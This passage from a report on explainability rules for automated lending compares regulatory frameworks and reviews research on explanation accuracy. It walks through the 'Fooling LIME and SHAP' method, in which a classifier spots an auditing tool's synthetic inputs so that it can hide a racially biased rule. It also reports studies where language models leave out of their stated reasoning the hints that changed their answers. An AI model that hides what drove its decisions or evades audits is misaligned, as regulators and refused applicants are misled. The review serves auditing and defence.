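A fixed threshold makes it easy to see who has complied, but it can also permit a known amount of harm. Suppose a regulator adopted the Harvard test and required explanations to be faithful in 95% of cases. A lender that refused 10,000 people a year could send 500 of them unfaithful explanations, like the letter about the 25% ratio, and still pass. Those 500 might not be a random selection, because explanation tools may do worst on unusual applicants, who are also the people a loan officer would find hardest to advise.

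Terms like "suitable" and "meaningful" avoid this, because each applicant can argue that her letter falls short. But she has to notice the fault and then pay for a lawyer or persuade a regulator to act, and most people who receive a plausible letter will do neither.

The two approaches work better together. A regulator could use a percentage to decide which lenders to investigate, while the law still required every letter to be accurate. A lender that met the percentage could not use that as a defence against an applicant who showed that her letter was wrong. None of the frameworks combines the two, although the Harvard proposal comes close, because its test identifies which explanations are unfaithful as well as counting them.

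### When the lender says it cannot explain

The frameworks disagree most about what a lender must do when it cannot explain its model's decision. Rudin would keep such a model out of high-stakes decisions, and the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse. The EU expert group would sometimes accept logs and audits instead of an explanation, the Financial Stability Institute paper would allow waivers, and FUTURE-AI's panel would first ask whether anyone needs the explanation.

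The 25% letter suggests that lenders should have to prove this inability before relying on it. The lender couldn't read its black box, but it could have entered the same application with a debt ratio of 25% and seen another refusal. A few more runs would have shown that the true limit was 16% and that the missed payment mattered. These tests don't require access to the model's weights, and they take almost no work once the application is on file.

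A harder case would be a network whose inputs were hundreds of abstract numbers derived from an applicant's spending. The lender could still rerun the model but might not be able to describe the important inputs in words. The Court's approach seems right for lending here, because the lender chose those inputs and profits from them, and the applicant can't do anything about either.

ICO's *Task 3* mentions that an organisation can run a "challenger" model alongside a more interpretable one, provided it has established that this is lawful. The lender could avoid much of the problem by letting its formula make the decisions and using the network only to flag cases where the two disagree. A loan officer could then look at those applications again, and every applicant would still get reasons from a formula that people can read.

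### How Nannini, Balayn and Smith compared policies

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) compares how EU, US and UK communications, reports, regulations and standards, collected from official websites, treat explainability and related ideas such as transparency. It then looks for gaps between these policies and research in computer science, human-computer interaction and ethics. Nannini, Balayn and Smith describe it as the first analysis of this kind across the three jurisdictions.

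They concluded that policies often rest on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations". The EU emphasised explanation for oversight more than for the people affected, the US concentrated on research and innovation, and the UK mainly advised industry. Policy documents rarely specified who an explanation was for or what made it good enough. Providers could therefore choose the easiest solution or describe only the parts of a system that made them look good, and the 25% letter is a mild example of this.

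The review is a good overview of the policies, with some limits. The researchers chose documents partly by relevance, which leaves room for judgement, and many of the texts were still drafts. They also considered only documents from 2018 onwards, which excluded the US duty to give reasons for refusing credit. That duty dates from the 1970s and is the strongest protection an American applicant has. Nannini and colleagues also make a small error by swapping the numbers of the two NIST reports. The numbers are correct in their reference list, where the four principles are NISTIR 8312 and Broniatowski's report on psychology is NISTIR 8367.

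Nannini and colleagues' account of the AI Act's drafting helps to explain Article 86. In September 2022 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed a right to an explanation that covered the decision-making procedure, the main parameters and the related input data. Member states' representatives left this right out of the version they presented that November, and Nannini and colleagues concluded that the changes had weakened explanation for end users. The final Act does include a right to an explanation, but it refers only to the decision's "main elements". The committee's wording would have made it hard for a lender to omit the missed payment from its explanation.

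Since 2023, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment has settled that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which the review had treated as doubtful. The UK has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions but kept rights to information and human intervention. US bank regulators have withdrawn one of the few supervisory texts on explainability, so the finding that explanation comes second to innovation still looks right for the US, except in consumer credit.

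Nannini and colleagues expected ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2024, but it came out in 2025. They expected IEEE's standard on what makes a system explainable by July 2024, but it is still in development. They mainly recommended clearer terms. TS 6254 defines terms, but it treats transparency as separate from explainability, which adds another meaning to those already in use.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

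*Transparent AI* (2025) lists several demands that recent rules share, including stricter requirements for riskier systems, human oversight and a right for individuals to understand decisions about them, but it finds that few of those rules define a "sufficient" explanation. The paper is a broad overview and still calls the AI Act "proposed" a year after the EU adopted it, but the wording of Article 86 supports its finding about sufficiency.

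State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP contributions and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the team could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights.

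The study is based on nine questionnaires and six interviews. It appeared a month before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so it can't show how lawyers would assess the same explanations now. Its result is still a useful warning against judging letters by their clarity. Lawyers would probably find "debt ratio above 25%" much easier to follow than a SHAP chart, but an applicant who relied on that ratio to contest the refusal would be arguing about the wrong thing.

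*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a way to score countries' AI policies. A policy gets the top mark for explainability methods if it provides for different types of explanation, such as local and global, and for the needs of different groups. A separate scale covers whether non-experts can understand the system. The UK guidance would probably do well on both. But neither scale requires explanations to be correct, so a country could score highly on them while its lenders sent letters with false limits.

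### How independent the agreement is

Agreement among these expert groups is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently, because some of them drew on others' work. Phillips and colleagues cite the UK guidance (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020), which David Leslie attached to his comments to NIST on the draft principles. NIST's discussion of what can go wrong with a model also draws on guidance from the Federal Reserve. The IEEE authors cite the EU expert group.

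The standards bodies overlap too. The Alan Turing Institute, which co-wrote the UK guidance, also leads the UK's AI standards hub. Nannini and colleagues describe a workshop the hub ran in January 2023, where 20 experts from government and industry discussed the definitions of explainability, interpretability and transparency. Members of the ISO/IEC committee responsible for TS 6254 helped to lead the discussion, and the participants then prepared a written contribution for that committee.

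Several endorsements of counterfactuals also go back to the same few researchers. Doshi-Velez and Kortz took their definition of an explanation from one paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues and cited another in support of counterfactuals. Phillips and colleagues discuss the second paper too. Counterfactuals may still deserve their popularity, since a correct one would have spared the applicant a wasted year.

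The disagreements between the frameworks are more informative because their writers had read some of the same work. The NIST team knew that the UK guidance called for explaining both process and outcome, and still chose a principle that either one can satisfy. This was probably because NIST wanted principles for every kind of AI system, while the ICO was writing for organisations that owe someone an explanation.

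## Whether current AI systems can meet the demands

The letter with the false 25% limit was invented, but researchers have measured how often real systems make similar mistakes. They have tested three things the frameworks require: that explanations are true to the system, that people understand them, and that systems stop when they reach the limits of their knowledge. Older tests mostly cover methods such as LIME and SHAP, which analyse a model from outside. Many newer tests cover large language models, which write their own explanations.

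### A biased model that looked fair

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built racially biased classifiers to test whether the two methods would reveal the bias. Both methods learn about a model by running it on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies don't resemble any real person. The team trained a detector to tell the copies from real records. The classifiers used race for real records but switched to a feature unrelated to race for altered copies, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule. One of the datasets came from COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest.

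A lender could do the same. Suppose its form records income, yearly repayments and debt ratio, and the refused applicant earns £40,000 and repays £12,000, a ratio of 0.30. LIME might copy her application, change the income to £60,000 and leave the other figures alone. The copy can't be a real application, because its income and repayments give a ratio of 0.20, not 0.30. Software that detected the mismatch could apply the fair formula to the copy and decide real applications by postcode.

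The Harvard group's race test is harder to evade. If an examiner changes only the race on a real application, the altered version still looks real, so the test exposes the biased rule. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against the attack. Because the attack takes deliberate effort, it is evidence of what a dishonest lender could hide, but little evidence of how often explanations go wrong by accident.

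### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Another problem, even for lenders with nothing to hide, is that explanation methods can disagree about the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists and measured how often these methods disagree in practice. Of the people they interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

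One way to measure disagreement between methods is to count how many of their top-ranked features they share. For the refused loan, one lawful way of choosing reasons compares the applicant with the average applicant, and its top two features are the missed payment and the debt ratio. The other compares her with people who only just passed, and its top two are the debt ratio and income. The two methods share one feature out of two, so they agree by 50%.

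In that case both lists are correct, because they are answers to different questions. With a neural network, a data scientist often can't tell whether two methods give different results for this reason or because one of them is wrong. Krishna and colleagues called for better measures to settle this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead tries training the network so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This might help if the training makes the network behave more simply. But two methods can make the same mistake, so a lender that showed an examiner two matching explanations would not have proved either one accurate.

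### Planting a hint in the question

A language model can read an application, recommend a refusal and write the reasons for it. Many recent models also write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is not necessarily a record of how the model decided.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning disclosed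 this in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options. The other five added text, and these changed the answer to the hinted one 10,276 times. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate depended heavily on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | How often its reasoning mentioned the hint |
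|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag on the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models more often disclosed hints that involved breaking rules than hints that involved social pressure. This is a bad sign for lending, because a loan file is more likely to contain a colleague's opinion than an improperly obtained answer.

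Results also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young's main results came from one AI judge, but a second way of classifying the same cases raised the average to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. A regulator requiring 90% accuracy would first have to specify the hints and the judge.

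An applicant would be worse off than these percentages suggest, because she would see only the final answer. When Young searched for keywords that indicated a mention of the hint, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, but the method is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar faults without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might agree that applicant A is a safer borrower than B, then agree that B is safer than A, and give sensible reasons each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on the paper's tests but still weren't entirely reliable.

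### Crediting only what made a difference

Mentioning every hint would not solve the problem. Suppose a broker's note on the file recommends refusal, and the lender's language model refuses the loan. If the model would have refused without the note, a letter giving the note as the reason would be false.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models for both kinds of mistake. They gave each model a question with a user's suggested answer and asked it to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. They also ran the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but in at most one of the four runs without it.

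Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited them in 71% of cases, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of those that had made no difference. On a combined score where random guessing gets 0.50 and a perfect model gets 1, the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

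These poor scores seem to be partly due to training. Zhou and colleagues rewrote only the last line of answers from four small open models to match what the reruns had shown. Training on the corrected answers raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. Training Qwen3-8B to mention the suggestion in its reasoning instead left the score for its final answer at chance. A developer who wants applicants to get true reasons therefore has to train the model on the part of its output that applicants will read.

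The training helped least where a lender would need it. It barely improved how well models credited information in the system prompt, where companies usually put a language model's standing instructions, unseen by the customer. A lender might put its credit policy there. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, as they often do in a loan file, scores fell to between 0.75 and 0.79. The test also used questions with short factual answers, so the scores may not apply to credit decisions. Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model as a check when the stakes are high.

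### Explanations that can be rerun

Counterfactuals are easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model edits a text to reverse its own prediction, and researchers then run the model on the edited text to see whether the prediction changes. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Young, by contrast, found almost no link between a model's size and whether it disclosed a hint. The results are compatible because finding an edit that reverses a prediction is a different task from disclosing what actually led to it.

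The lender could use this test on every letter. If a letter says that an income of £57,500 would have been enough, the lender can check by running the model again with that figure. A pass wouldn't show that £57,500 is the lowest sufficient income, because £90,000 would pass too, so the lender should also try somewhat lower figures.

Asking a model to account for a mistake is less useful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged authors' ages, then learned the truth and explained their reasoning in 603 sessions. They blamed the text or the setup in only four sessions, but the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. A bank that investigates a bad refusal by questioning its chatbot could easily get a thoughtful apology that doesn't identify what went wrong.

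*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) shares the doubts about models' accounts of themselves but argues that existing accuracy tests don't suit such accounts. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision process. A lender should therefore test the model with the same request for reasons that the lender uses in practice. But a refused applicant mainly needs to know whether a different value for the cited factor would change the result, and rerunning the model with that value answers this reasonably well.

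### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic published traces of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute and drew a graph of the internal features that led to an answer. They strengthened or suppressed some of those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

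One prompt was 36 + 59. The graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schools teach. The answer was right and the explanation was clear, but the explanation didn't match the computation, and no test of the final answer could have revealed the mismatch.

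This method is the closest anyone has come to reading the rationale for one decision directly from a large network, but a lender couldn't yet send its output to an applicant. The researchers reported useful insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model didn't capture everything the original did. Even a short prompt could take hours of work, and a loan file runs to many pages. The method seems more promising for an expert witness in an important case, or for a developer who wants to know whether a model's explanations can be believed.

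### Which accuracy demands the systems meet

A lender that simply passes on the reasons a language model gives risks breaking the GDPR and US credit law, which both require true reasons, and failing to meet NIST's Explanation Accuracy principle. Based on evidence from Zhou and colleagues, most of the frontier models they tested would often miss that standard, at least when a suggestion had influenced the result.

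The same text could also earn level 3 under IEEE 7001 if it appeared promptly, and count as an explanation under ISO/IEC TS 6254 if it gave sufficient grounds for the refusal. A lender could meet the Harvard group's demand for local faithfulness by rerunning the model on similar applications and correcting the letter before sending it. The experiments leave Article 86 of the AI Act mostly untested, because they don't test whether a model can describe its own role in a loan officer's decision. The bank is better placed to describe that role anyway.

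### Where a readable model avoids the problem

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box. This works for the three-line formula because there is no second model to misdescribe it, and a trick like the one Slack and colleagues used would be visible as an extra rule. If the formula predicts defaults about as well as a neural network, as her evidence on similar kinds of data suggests it might, a lender has little reason to try to solve the problem of explaining a black box accurately.

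The argument is weaker where the inputs are text or images. Nobody has built a scorecard that matches the best neural networks at interpreting X-rays or letters of complaint. Feeding a neural network's output into a simple formula can make a system look easier to understand than it is. Suppose the lender's language model rates each applicant's "financial discipline" from 0 to 10 based on her bank statements, and a simple formula combines that rating with her income and debts. Anyone could follow the formula, but if the lender's letter gave "low financial discipline" as the reason for refusing a loan, the applicant still wouldn't know how the language model chose her rating.

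Even with a readable formula, the lender still chooses which reasons go in the letter. It can select the most convenient ones, or have a chatbot write the letter and fail to check it. The formula also scores people with no credit history without showing that their scores are less certain. Rudin's proposal deals with one of the three demands very well for one large class of decisions, but a lender that adopts it still has to test whether people understand the result.

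### Whether explanations help people decide

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants saw functionally identical models that differed only in how many features they used and whether they showed the formula or only the result.

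People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped. People who could see the model's formula were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as one involving an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded people, so they paid less attention to what was strange about the case.

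A loan officer could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a clerk types the refused applicant's income as £400,000 instead of £40,000. Her score becomes 16 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 13.7, which is high enough for approval. An officer who checks the arithmetic will find it correct, and may be less likely to wonder why the score is so high than one who sees only "approve: 13.7". The officer still needs the figures to find the typing error, so this isn't a reason to hide them. A warning that the income is far outside the usual range would probably help more than another display of the formula.

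Reviews that pool many experiments have found similar results. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than they did alone, but no better than people who saw the predictions without explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Some designs can work better than these averages suggest, and many experiments last an hour and use people who have no stake in the result. Still, a bank that adds explanations to a loan officer's screen has no good reason to expect better decisions until it has tested for them.

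In a 2020 study, Buçinca and colleagues found that people's opinions of an AI system didn't predict how well they performed with it. Nor did success on an artificial task, such as guessing what the AI would answer, predict success on a real decision. This is a problem for much of the research on explanations, including the simulation tests that NIST describes, which are popular partly because they are easier to run.

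A refused applicant, however, has a task close to predicting the model, since she wants to know whether she would pass with a smaller debt. The experiments on apartment prices suggest that a short, readable model can help with that. NIST's Meaningful principle and the UK guidance's aim of helping people change their behaviour therefore look achievable for simple scoring systems. Loan officers and doctors instead need to notice when the system is wrong, and explanations haven't reliably helped them do so. Bank model-risk rules call for staff to question a model when its results look strange, and FUTURE-AI recommends testing how explanations affect clinicians' performance.

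Under the EU expert group's checklist, organisations should survey users on whether they understand decisions. A survey would show that a letter was confusing, but it might well miss the problem with the letter that gave a false 25% limit, because readers would confidently report that they understood it. Testing whether applicants can use their right to contest a decision is even harder. A proper study would give applicants real or realistic refusals, plant errors in some, and count how many people found the error and got it corrected.

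### How often leading models guess

Tests of knowledge limits have improved much since NIST's team reported finding little work on the subject. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models get no search engine or other tools, and they are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

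A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal fuel, to one decimal place. The correct reply is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The company then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

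The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, counting only the questions it didn't get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives far lower rates for Google's models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

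The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these figures show roughly what would happen if each model answered 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 170 | 180 | 50% |
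| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but makes fewer mistakes overall because it gets more questions right. Fable also gets 310 more questions right than Argon, which makes a sixth as many mistakes but leaves about half the questions without a full answer. Someone who can check the answers might therefore prefer Fable, while someone who can't might prefer Argon. A lender faces the same choice when it decides how uncertain a case must be before a person takes over.

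Guessing doesn't fall steadily as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, Astra's stronger successor was at 59%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%. Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend at least as much on its training as on its capability, so a buyer has to check the rate for each new version.

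### From trivia to decisions

These questions are still some way from a loan application. The company's Decision Index v2.1 comes closer. It covers "decision models", which choose among fixed options and attach a probability to each, and some of its tasks involve documents such as résumés and invoices. Artificial Analysis scores each decision as

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability that the model gave its choice, and c is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right choice made with 90% confidence scores 99.5. A wrong one scores 9.5 with 90% confidence but 37.5 with 50%, so the model loses less if it was unsure. Another part of the index rewords the question or moves the options around, and gives no points if the choice changes. A lender could apply the same check by seeing whether its system still refuses the applicant when the form lists her debts before her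 income.

NIST's framework makes the strictest demand here, and the tests cover only the half about confidence. They show that some models usually decline to answer when they lack an answer, so this half is achievable, though several of the most capable models fall far short. The other half requires a system to work only in the conditions it was designed for. A general-purpose language model has no clear limits on those conditions, and a trivia test can't check whether it stays within them. For lending, a separate check for missing credit histories would be more dependable.

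Under the EU expert group's framework, the UK guidance and the bank rules, organisations need only report or document a system's limits. A bank could meet that demand with a model that guesses 59% of the time, as long as the bank documented that figure.
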